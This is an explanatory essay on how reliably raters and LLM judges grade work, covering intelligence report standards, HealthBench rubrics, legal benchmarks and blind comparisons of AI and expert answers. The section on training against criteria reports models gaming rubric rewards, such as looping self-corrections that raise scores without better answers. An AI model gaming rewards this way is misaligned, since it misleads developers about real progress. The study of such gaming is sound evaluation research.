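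A later study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), avoided these problems by having every rater read every report. The 15 raters had or were taking research degrees in the humanities and had experience marking essays. After two hours of training, they spent four days rating 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out consistency with earlier reports because there were none. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater's total (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50), 0.61 for the average of three raters, and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

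These raters were not intelligence professionals, and the problems included all the information needed to solve them. Experienced evaluators might agree more closely, but real reports are harder to judge. The researchers advised using at least three raters.

The choice of criteria mattered almost as much as the number of raters. Leaving out the standard on visual material raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling their number. Marks for accurate judgments were also only weakly related to marks on the other standards, and leaving out both standards would have made the scale more internally consistent. The researchers defended dropping visuals, which mattered little for these problems. Dropping accuracy on the same statistical grounds would be a mistake, because the total would no longer reflect accuracy, which readers of intelligence reports badly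 need.

Afterwards the raters complained of "box-ticking". One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer did it badly. Another described a report that scored very well for its clear message although it did not answer the question. Raters also disliked having to give a writer who stated a probability without explaining it a "fair", a higher rating than they could give one who tried to explain it and made a mistake.

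Melbourne researchers have developed an alternative, the Reasoning Stress Test, in which raters look for particular kinds of flaw. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a post recruiting volunteers to compare the two methods, acknowledges that raters using the new test ignore a report's other strengths. Reports get no credit for headings, but a cautious report that attempts little may still do well because it contains fewer flaws to find.

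### What more raters can fix

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability improves when several raters' scores are averaged. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability

rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.40, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.20 / 1.80 = 0.67, and the average of six has a reliability of 2.40 / 3.00 = 0.80. As with the panels of surgeons and essay markers, averaging six raters cuts the error variance from 0.60 to 0.10 and leaves the 0.40 from real differences between reports unchanged.

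The formula fits the 2019 results well:

| Raters | Reliability found | Predicted from one rater's 0.366 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The error shrinks only if the raters make different mistakes. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.40 comes from the raters all liking headings, and only 0.25 from the quality of the reasoning. For six raters the formula still gives 0.80, but the quality of the reasoning accounts for only 0.25 / 0.50, or half, of the variation in their average score. Even an unlimited number of raters could not raise that share above 0.25 / 0.40, or 63%, although the formula would put their reliability at 1. A panel of copies of one LLM judge would be especially prone to shared biases of this kind.

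The formula also assumes that raters work independently, whereas the ODNI's first two raters discuss each report. Discussion can correct one rater's mistake or spread it to the other. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether discussion makes ratings more reliable than simple averaging does.

### CREATE and SWARM

The reports in these experiments came from CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), a programme to improve analysts' reasoning. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the programme. According to IARPA's *CREATE*, four universities built software for groups of analysts to reason together, a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped test it, and the programme ended in February 2020.

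Melbourne's entry was a platform called SWARM. Members of a team write competing analyses of a problem, comment on each other's work and rate it from 0 to 100. The analysis with the highest average rating becomes the draft of the team's report, which members then edit. If members give higher ratings to analyses with some irrelevant quality, the team's report will tend to have more of that quality.

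*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports they wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of the others. *The SWARM Platform*, by Hunt Lab, the group that developed SWARM, reports that Melbourne was the only one of the four teams to reach the programme's second phase.

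The effect is very large, though the developers were testing their own product. It is also for the quality of reasoning, and an agency would want to know whether the conclusions were right more often.

### Does better-rated reasoning lead to truer conclusions?

A report can be well presented, soundly argued or correct, and none of these guarantees the others. "Sound" here means that the evidence and reasoning justify the conclusion with the stated degree of certainty. (Logicians use the word more strictly, for arguments whose conclusions must be true.)

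One puzzle that SWARM teams worked on shows the difference between the three qualities. Groups A and B have 100 members each. In Group A 20% have a flying licence, and in Group B 60% do. Someone drawn at random from the 200 has no licence. How likely is this person to belong to Group A? One team counted the people without licences, 80 in Group A and 40 in Group B, and answered 80/120, or 67%. Another team introduced Bayes' theorem, defined its symbols and substituted the numbers, but did the calculation for a person who *has* a licence and answered 25%.

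The second answer is wrong, though it looks more expert. The first is sound, but anyone who used it to bet on Group A would still lose one time in three. Someone who picked Group A on a whim would win just as often.

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, used such puzzles to test whether people choosing the better-reasoned answer also tend to choose the more accurate one. They collected 279 written answers to 17 problems with known solutions. Raters saw a problem with two teams' answers and chose the one with the better justification. When one answer was more accurate than the other, 218 novices recruited online chose it 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six specialists in logic or the psychology of reasoning, who judged nine of the problems, chose it 74% of the time.

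So highly rated reasoning is linked to more accurate answers, at least on puzzles. But the raters could see the teams' answers as well as their arguments, and could sometimes have solved the problem themselves. On one visual pattern puzzle, novices preferred the more accurate answer 98% of the time, which may be weak evidence that they can judge arguments. Nobody can check a forecast this way before the event.

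The results were much weaker on the problems that most resembled forecasting. One asked teams to predict the next move in a real game of checkers, and another to estimate the number of sweets in a jar. Novices chose the more accurate answer 52% of the time for checkers and 51% for the sweets, no better than guessing. The specialists did not judge either problem. They scored only 44% on the flying-licence puzzle, but so few teams had solved it that most of the pairs probably contained two wrong answers.

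Longer answers also tended to be more accurate, so a rater could do reasonably well on these puzzles just by favouring them, much as the early essay-scoring programs did with essays. An answer's word count had a correlation of 0.27 with its accuracy. The share of comparisons it won had a correlation with accuracy of 0.41 when specialists were judging and 0.34 when novices were. A statistical model that used 121 measures of the text, many of them based on counting kinds of words, predicted the raters' choices fairly well, with correlations above 0.5.

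Researchers who study forecasting have criticised the agencies on this point. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that the agencies had placed a "massive institutional bet" on the assumption that analysts who follow the standards will be more accurate. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, noted that the profession's norms had evolved idiosyncratically. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises their proposal that agencies should test their methods scientifically.

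Mandel and Tetlock had made more specific objections with two colleagues, Chang and Berdini. ICD 203 tells analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and agencies have widely recommended structured techniques for this purpose. The four researchers pointed out that a technique that cures overconfidence may produce underconfidence instead. Breaking a judgment into many small steps also creates more chances for error, and the errors can accumulate. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 structured techniques by Coulthart, who found credible research on only three and consistent support for only one.

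The critics are right that the agencies should have to prove the link between good reasoning and accurate judgment. Marcoci and colleagues themselves called it untested in 2018, and the later puzzle study is only a start. A proper test would need many reports on real questions, rated before the events and scored for accuracy afterwards, with some allowance for length. The directive's fixed vocabulary would help, because researchers can check whether events that analysts called "likely" happened 55–80% of the time. They could then see whether reports with higher tradecraft ratings were more accurate.

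Defenders of the standards can reply that sound reasoning is useful even when a forecast fails. Under ICD 203, analysts should explain what would follow if their assumptions proved wrong and which signs would change their minds. A minister who reads such a report can notice when the forecast is starting to fail, and can reject one assumption without rejecting the rest of the report.

The Iraq case partly supports this reply. Much of the argument that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested on a source known as Curve Ball, and the only American intelligence official to have met him raised doubts about his credibility. A proper description of the source would have let readers discount the claim without knowing what weapons Iraq had, though they might not have done so. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied to the official that "this war's going to happen regardless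 of what Curve Ball said".

If an agency wants readers to be able to question its reports, it can justify grading the reports on their reasoning, even without evidence that the grades predict accuracy. But it would need that evidence before using the grades to decide which of two conflicting reports to believe.

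## HealthBench and similar tests: scoring against criteria written by experts

The intelligence agencies' rating scale applies the same standards to every report, which is partly why writers could earn marks just for using headings. An alternative is to write separate criteria for each question, based on what a good answer would contain. OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, released in May 2025. Similar tests now cover legal work, engineering and other professions.

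### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). The model being tested replies to the last message in each conversation. Physicians wrote 48,562 unique criteria for grading the replies (National Law Review, *HealthBench*). Each criterion has a description and a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

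In an invented case, a woman writes that her father, who takes a blood thinner, hit his head an hour ago but feels fine. The model replies, "He should go to hospital today even if he feels fine, because blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely. Give him ibuprofen if his head hurts."

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises medical assessment today, although he feels fine | +10 | Yes |
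| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | +6 | No |
| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding more likely | +5 | Yes |
| Asks which blood thinner he takes | +4 | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin, which can worsen bleeding | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 25, or 28%. Adding a list of warning signs would raise the score to 52%, even with the ibuprofen advice still in place. Removing the ibuprofen advice instead would raise it to 60%. If the reply then told him to take an extra blood thinner tablet, which could kill him, it would still score 60% because no criterion mentions that.

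The choice of criteria can also change how models compare. OpenAI reports results for the full test, for a subset of difficult conversations called HealthBench Hard, and for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
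| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o is far behind on the full test but only seven points behind on Consensus, where the smaller GPT-5 model scores higher than the larger one. Criteria that several physicians endorse are easier to defend, but they probably cover basics that most models already get right.

### Checking the judge against physicians

Researchers can test LLM judges on OpenAI's file of 29,511 replies that physicians graded on 34 widely shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 physician verdicts in the file. The usual measure of agreement is *macro-F1*, the average of two scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". Each score is twice the number of times both graders gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the first grader gave it plus the number of times the second did.

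For the two graders in the introduction who each passed 80 of 100 answers, this gives 134/160 = 0.84 for passes and 14/40 = 0.35 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.59. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, prefers macro-F1 to raw agreement (74% for these two graders) because it is less sensitive to one verdict being much more common than the other. But 0.59 looks better than the kappa of 0.19 for the same grades. When both graders pass the same share of answers, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so random grading scores 0.5.

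In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same replies. Their macro-F1 was 0.756 and their kappa was 0.512, which matches the formula. On 52 cases from the original HealthBench file, macro-F1 was 0.728 between physicians and about 0.67 between LLM judges and physicians. These values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.34. The judges were therefore somewhat worse than a second physician, and the physicians agreed only moderately with each other.

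Because the two physicians disagreed on some criteria, their total scores for a reply differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where full marks are 1. Random differences of this size largely cancel out when scores are averaged over thousands of conversations, but averaging would not correct for leniency that the graders share.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the criteria. *ClinConsensus* found that its physicians often disagreed about plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Agreement also varies with the type of criterion. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on positive criteria than on negative ones (0.768 against 0.920 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure). The errors listed in negative criteria are probably rare, so both graders can easily see that a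 reply didn't make them.

Even so, criteria seem to help the judge. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54 when the judge used criteria and 0.26 when it did not. The reported p-values imply a sample of only about 50 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models outperformed doctors on HealthBench. Such a result depends on the conditions the doctors worked under. In *MedRealMM*, answers from physicians who had ample time and free access to reference materials scored higher than both the physicians' ordinary online replies and the best model's answers.

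### Longer answers and unexpected errors

A score that counts criteria tends to reward long answers, because each extra sentence might meet another criterion. By 2026, some published rankings adjusted for length. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists length-adjusted scores for both HealthBench and its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional. The adjustment can also raise a model's score. In LLMReference's *HealthBench*, the top-ranked model, a version of GPT-5.6, scores 55.6 before adjustment and 57.0 after.

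Whether to adjust scores for length depends on what the test is meant to measure. A busy doctor may count brevity as part of a good answer, but a patient who needed to hear about a warning sign isn't helped by a concise reply that omits it.

HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks based on real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. A short list is easier to review, but it leaves more room for errors like the extra blood thinner tablet.

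Farrow and colleagues tested how often criteria miss such errors. They took replies from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or an invented study, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined a sample of the altered replies. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

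A judge then scored both versions against the test's own criteria. The most common result on every test was a tie. On HealthBench, the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered version did. On HealthBench Professional, the scores were nearly useless for telling the versions apart. Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria caught least often, though reviewers unanimously agreed that dosing errors mattered.

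The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence that an answer is safe. It can't show how often real answers go wrong, because the errors were planted and the original replies may have contained other mistakes.

### Criteria on which everyone agrees

Better criteria might improve physicians' moderate agreement, and Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agents test (MKA) seems to support this. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 professional tasks that require reading drawings, charts, scans and other files. In one of ten similar tasks released separately as public examples, a workforce planner has to trace staff movements between 15 departments and, for each department, rank the departments its staff came from. The 200 tasks average 71 criteria each, with weights from 1 to 5.

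Three experts independently graded one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks. They were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.996. An LLM judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91.

Singh and colleagues expected near-unanimity because the criteria are objective checks that state the correct value, the permitted margin of error or the required format. The LLM judge does not see the files the work is based on. In effect, MKA has an answer key, divided into about 70 pieces per task. The experts' agreement shows people can apply the key consistently, but doesn't show that it is correct or covers everything important.

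The study also left out the two lowest weights. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's agreement with experts may not hold exactly for minor formatting checks.

Checks of this kind work well for grading whether figures were extracted correctly from a chart. They are less suited to deciding whether a staffing review makes a sensible recommendation, identifies the department in most trouble, or is something a manager could act on. Experts may disagree on such judgments, as the Bank of England's rate-setters did. A health test could also get a kappa near 1 by dropping every criterion that calls for judgment.

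### Averages, all-pass scores and gates

Even when graders agree on every criterion, someone has to decide how to combine the verdicts into a score. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark in which models read case documents and produce memos, deposition summaries and other legal work. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, with 120 private tasks and a median of 55 criteria per task. The main score used to be the share of criteria met.

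Version 1.1 gives zero for any task where the work has a *material hallucination*, meaning a serious false or unsupported statement about the case documents. Harvey had asked legal experts to choose between pieces of work, and hallucinations were a main reason they preferred one comprehensive piece to another. A list of criteria is bad at catching hallucinations. If a memo includes an invented termination clause, no criterion is likely to mention it, because the clause doesn't exist. Even if one did, failing it would lower the score by less than 2%.

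The new main score also requires the work to meet every criterion. Three invented memos, each graded on 50 criteria, show what the choices do:

| | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 50 | 49 | 30 |
| Material hallucination | Yes | No | No |
| Average | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| All-pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Average with gate | 0% | 98% | 60% |
| All-pass with gate | Fail | Fail | Fail |

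An average measures how much of the requested work is there, so strengths can offset weaknesses. An all-pass score measures whether the work is complete, and scores Memo B no higher than Memo C. A *gate* fails the whole document for a single specified fault, which suits a reader who can't safely use any part of a document with that fault. HealthBench's negative points are a compromise, since an error lowers the score but the answer can make up the points elsewhere.

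Harvey's finding supports the gate but not the all-pass rule. Artificial Analysis uses a gate with partial credit in AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks. A model scores zero if it breaks a forbidden-action rule; otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completes. On the legal test, Artificial Analysis also reports how often work misses only one or two criteria.

All-pass scores are also unreliable when the judge makes mistakes, which is why Singh and colleagues do not report one for MKA. Their judge wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that experts passed. If those mistakes were independent, flawless work graded on 71 criteria would pass all of them only about 22% of the time. Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by using three judges and recording the share of judges that pass the work on every criterion.

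LAB-AA's gate relies on one LLM to list suspected hallucinations and another to try to dismiss them. This check covers claims about the case documents but not citations to case law, so an invented court ruling would not trigger the gate.

### An alpha of 0.999 and a kappa of 0.439

Reported agreement figures need checking too. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges apply about 2,400 medical criteria to 200 answers. For the same judgments, they report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999 and an average kappa between pairs of judges of 0.439. They attribute the gap to one verdict being much more common than the other, which they say pushed alpha towards 1.

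Imbalance normally has the opposite effect, as it did for the two graders in the introduction. In a more extreme case, two judges each pass 990 of 1,000 criteria and agree on 980 of the passes, but on none of the fails. Their agreement is 98%, but chance alone would produce 98.02%, so kappa and alpha are both about −0.01.

An alpha of 0.999 would require almost perfect agreement. With two possible verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance can't be much above 0.5, so a pair of judges could differ on only about one verdict in 2,000. Only a handful of the 2,400 criteria could have had even one dissenting judge. Yet the other judges' total scores for an answer differed from GPT-4.1's by an average of 0.22 to 0.52, which would be impossible if nearly all their verdicts matched.

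The alpha is therefore either miscalculated or a measure of something other than agreement on individual verdicts. The other figures are consistent with each other, since the Spearman-Brown formula converts the single-judge ICC of 0.553 into the reported 0.881 for six judges. GPT-4.1 alone graded the study's main results, so the single-judge figure better indicates how reliable each answer's score was.

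### Training a model to meet the criteria

Wang and colleagues checked the judges because they wanted to use them to train a model. They had an LLM write criteria for thousands of medical conversations, using HealthBench's criteria as examples, and rewarded a small model for meeting the new criteria. The small model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 7.0 to 37.3.

Much of the gain came from more complete answers. The completeness score rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and the accuracy score from 24.1 to 38.1, while the communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 42.1. The rise in accuracy suggests that the model probably improved. But the researchers excluded only the Hard conversations when choosing training examples, so the training and the test shared a style of criteria and probably many of the same omissions. Neither would penalize an error that both sets of criteria omit. Farrow and colleagues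 cite separate work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which training on such scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

The clearest evidence of models gaming criteria comes from mathematics, where researchers can check answers against a key. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, studied a model trained with criteria that rewarded visible effort, such as checking and correcting its own work. In 48.1% of its attempts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model corrected itself repeatedly, often without finishing. This raised its score on the criteria without improving its answers.

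A single score for the whole solution can also reward bad reasoning. In 1,000 solutions from a model before this training, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and would have received the same reward as the correct steps. Xie and colleagues tied each criterion to a particular step and kept this reward separate from the reward for a correct answer. The looping fell to 26.5% but remained common. In medical advice or policy analysis, where there is no final answer to check, developers could easily mistake this kind of gaming for progress.

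### Designing a rubric

People who do the work should write the criteria, and someone else in the same profession should check them. The experts who wrote MKA's criteria each had at least five years' experience. They completed the task before a colleague reviewed it, and wrote a justification for nearly every criterion. LLMs can draft criteria, but Wang and colleagues found that without expert examples they reused generic ones, such as asking for clear and concise language. A model trained on criteria drafted without examples scored 10.7 on HealthBench Hard, while one trained on criteria drafted with examples scored 17.9. Where experts have different standards, as the readers of the 1961 essays did, the criteria should not depend on one expert's preferences.

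Designers should weight each criterion by how much it matters to the person using the answer. It helps to score a few invented answers first, including one that is thorough but dangerous. If the dangerous answer outscores a safe but thin one, the rubric needs a larger penalty or a gate. The number of criteria also matters, since ten one-point criteria about dates count as much as one ten-point criterion about whether the conclusion follows.

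Specific criteria are better for catching errors because they give the judge a fact to check. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, criteria written for the particular question separated original from altered replies somewhat better than general ones. But a judge using only factual criteria may not notice that an argument is incoherent. It is sensible to use both kinds and report agreement on each separately, so that agreement on easy factual checks doesn't hide disagreement about the reasoning.

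Graders also need *anchors*, which are descriptions or examples of what earns each mark. Wang and colleagues told their model to reserve −8 to −10 points for potentially life-threatening errors and to give +1 to +3 for good standard practice. For yes-or-no criteria, borderline examples are more useful. The physicians in *ClinConsensus* might have agreed more often if the rubric had made clear whether an implied warning counts.

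A pilot can expose these problems before the full grading starts. At least two experts should grade the same sample independently, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the criteria that caused them. Candidate LLM judges should grade the sample more than once. *JHealthBench-L* excluded any judge whose verdicts matched across three gradings less than 90% of the time. When the judge and a tested model came from the same developer, it also reported that model's rank under a second judge. Planting errors in good answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, tests both the criteria and the judge.

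Finally, the rubric should include a criterion for false or dangerous content that the other criteria don't cover. LLM judges cannot yet apply such a criterion reliably. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for particular types of error, the judge caught 91% of the invented evidence but also flagged real studies, especially recent ones. They also checked each claim in pairs of tied replies against web searches, which caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, so an expert should review each flag before it reduces a score to zero.

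## Contract law and moral advice: blind comparisons that favour the AI answer

To write a rubric, someone must decide in advance what a good answer contains. A blind pairwise comparison avoids this step, because the grader only has to choose between two answers, without knowing who wrote either. In several such studies, people have preferred a language model's answer to a human expert's, and in contract law the graders were experts themselves.

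### Sixteen professors and forty questions

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) invited all 60 American professors who had recently taught contract law from the same casebook to take part. Sixteen did, from 14 law schools. Each proposed eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40: ten each on particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical cases and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and tries to withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway there. One policy question asks why the law lets the parties to a contract fix the damages in advance.

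Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research if possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but could also consult the casebook. The researchers prompted both systems for brief, direct answers of about 90 words, with a maximum of 155. They based these lengths on the sample answers that professors had submitted with their own questions.

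Finally, the professors compared pairs of answers, never including their own, and had to choose the one they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. In a trial run, each choice took about 45 seconds. The professors made 2,918 comparisons, a few of them between the two LLMs. When they compared an LLM's answer with a professor's, they chose the LLM's 75.33% of the time. The LLMs' advantage was about the same for all four types of question, and even the professor who liked the LLM answers least chose them 56% of the time.

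The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average, they flagged 12.06% of professors' answers and 3.53% of the LLMs'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to nearly 40%. These flags suggest that the professors preferred the LLMs' answers for more than their polish, because a judge choosing between two good answers has no reason to call either harmful. But each flag is an opinion formed in under a minute, and the researchers did not check the flagged answers for legal errors.

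The professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. The swimming race is one of these, since American law generally stops people from withdrawing such an offer once someone has begun to perform. The professors labelled the law as vague or unsettled for only ten questions. A few professors could have written an answer key for the 24 clear questions and marked accuracy separately. Salinas and colleagues wanted to measure the profession's shared standard of judgment instead, so their results do not show how often an answer won because it was right.

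The conditions probably helped the LLMs. Writing 90 words in three minutes means writing 30 words a minute without pausing to think. A professor with half an hour and the casebook might do much better, as physicians did in the Chinese test *MedRealMM* when they had ample time. But the professors made their comparisons in August 2025, and newer LLMs may well be stronger.

The comparison is fair for a student deciding whether to email a professor or ask a chatbot, because professors really are short of time, a limit chatbots don't have. It is much weaker evidence about practising law, where a lawyer has to find out the facts, research the authorities, draft documents and advise a client whose interests may change. Salinas and colleagues also point out that they measured which answers professors preferred, not what students learned.

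### Putting every answer on one scale

The professors did not all answer the same questions, so their raw win rates are hard to compare. Salinas and colleagues therefore also used the Bradley-Terry model, which No More Marking's type of comparative judgement relies on as well. It gives each competitor *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Only differences between strengths matter, so researchers usually set the average to zero. Two professors who were never compared with each other can still go on the same scale if both were compared with the same opponents.

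The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same idea in different units. A competitor who wins with probability *p* has a lead of

D = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.7533, the odds of winning are 0.7533 / 0.2467 = 3.05, and the lead is about 194 Elo points.

The basic model assumes that one number describes each competitor, whoever the judge is, whatever the question and whoever the opponent. It also treats the comparisons as independent, although the same judges and answers keep recurring. (Salinas and colleagues used error estimates that are less sensitive to such violations.)

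The reported win rates fit a single Elo scale poorly. Gemini beat the professors 75.92% of the time and NotebookLM beat them 74.75% of the time. Those rates would put Gemini about 11 Elo points ahead of NotebookLM, enough to win 52% of their direct comparisons. Gemini actually won about 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 68 points. Chance may explain some of the gap. Professors may also look for different things when comparing two polished answers than when comparing one with a colleague's hurried note.

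A single scale also hides differences between judges. An LLM would win 75% of comparisons if every judge had a 75% chance of choosing it, or if three-quarters of the judges always chose it and the rest never did. Its Elo lead would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a quarter of the professors would consistently object to giving their students the LLM's answers. The contract-law results are closer to the first case, since every judge chose the LLMs more often than not.

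Opposing preferences can cancel out. Suppose one-third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same strength and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Anyone who saw only those strengths would think the judges could not tell the answers apart, although each judge has a definite ranking.

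### Did the professors share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a common professional standard. Their main evidence is that the professors agreed with each other more often than a calculated minimum. Two professors judging the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from another professor, made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. The researchers compared these figures with a minimum of |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of judges who chose Gemini for a given pair.

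This comparison can't count against their argument, because agreement never falls below the minimum. If four judges split two against two, the most they can disagree, two of the six pairs still agree. That is 33%, compared with a minimum of zero, so the judges would appear to share a standard even then.

Two judges who ignored the answers and picked Gemini at random 76% of the time would agree 0.76² + 0.24² = 63.5% of the time. Using this more demanding baseline as the chance level gives a kappa of about 0.37 for policy questions, 0.12 for cases and statutes, and 0.04 for the other two types. These estimates are rough because the preference for Gemini varied a little by type, but only the agreement on policy questions is clearly better than chance.

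The professors' win rates are better evidence that the judges shared a standard. If the judges had ignored what the answers said, every professor would have won about 25% of the time against the LLMs. The actual rates ranged from 3% to 51%, so the judges broadly agreed on whose answers were good. But they might have agreed for a reason that has little to do with law, such as a shared preference for longer answers.

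### Length, fluency and confidence

A judge with 45 seconds has good reason to use shortcuts, such as taking length as a sign of thoroughness, fluent prose as a sign of expertise, and a confident tone as a sign that there is little to doubt. LLMs can produce all three at no extra effort, whether or not the content justifies them.

Researchers often estimate these effects with a *style-controlled regression*, such as

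ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × (difference in length) + *b*₂ × (difference in confidence) + …

Here *p* is the probability that a judge prefers the LLM's answer, and the *b*s measure how much each feature affects the choice. The number *a* is the advantage the LLM would still have if the two answers matched on every measured feature. If *a* were 0.4, the LLM would win 60% of comparisons between answers of the same length and style.

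Salinas and colleagues used a variation on this method. They measured seven features of the wording, used those features alone to predict how often the LLMs would win, and compared the predictions with the results. Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) had 1.9 times the odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 65%. Confident wording made no clear difference. Answers that were easier to read, or that contained more questions and other prompts for the student, did worse. The LLMs won more often than predicted, and the researchers concluded that style explains only part of the LLMs' advantage.

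This is probably right, but the unexplained part is not a measure of legal quality. The seven features come from things a program can easily count, such as words and question marks. Two answers can match on all seven while one reads much more smoothly, and any effect of that fluency will then end up in the unexplained part of the regression.

The method can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose one answer about the swimming race says that people can usually withdraw an offer before anyone accepts it, and a second answer adds that this offer became binding when the swimmers set off. The second answer is longer, but it wins because the addition is correct and decides the case. If good answers are generally longer for this kind of reason, the regression will attribute their wins to length and understate the LLM's advantage. Collecting more answers of the same kind won't solve the problem,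 because the better answers will still tend to be longer.

To separate the effect of length from that of legal content, an editor could pad some answers without adding any law and shorten others without losing any. Judges could then compare the edited versions. Walsh and Ivan tested an automated scorer in a similar way, by pasting students' answers in twice. Salinas and colleagues suggest that future work randomly vary the style of answers.

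### Moral advice: perceived expertise and expertise

Early comparisons in philosophy tested whether readers could tell a machine's answers from a philosopher's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, then asked readers to pick Dennett's answer to each question from a set of five. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary participants did little better than guessing. The model could evidently imitate Dennett's style and familiar positions, but the test did not measure whether its arguments were good.

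Later studies asked people to rate quality. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral judgments written by GPT-4 or by university undergraduates. The raters, who did not know the source, thought GPT-4's explanations were more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes this result to style.

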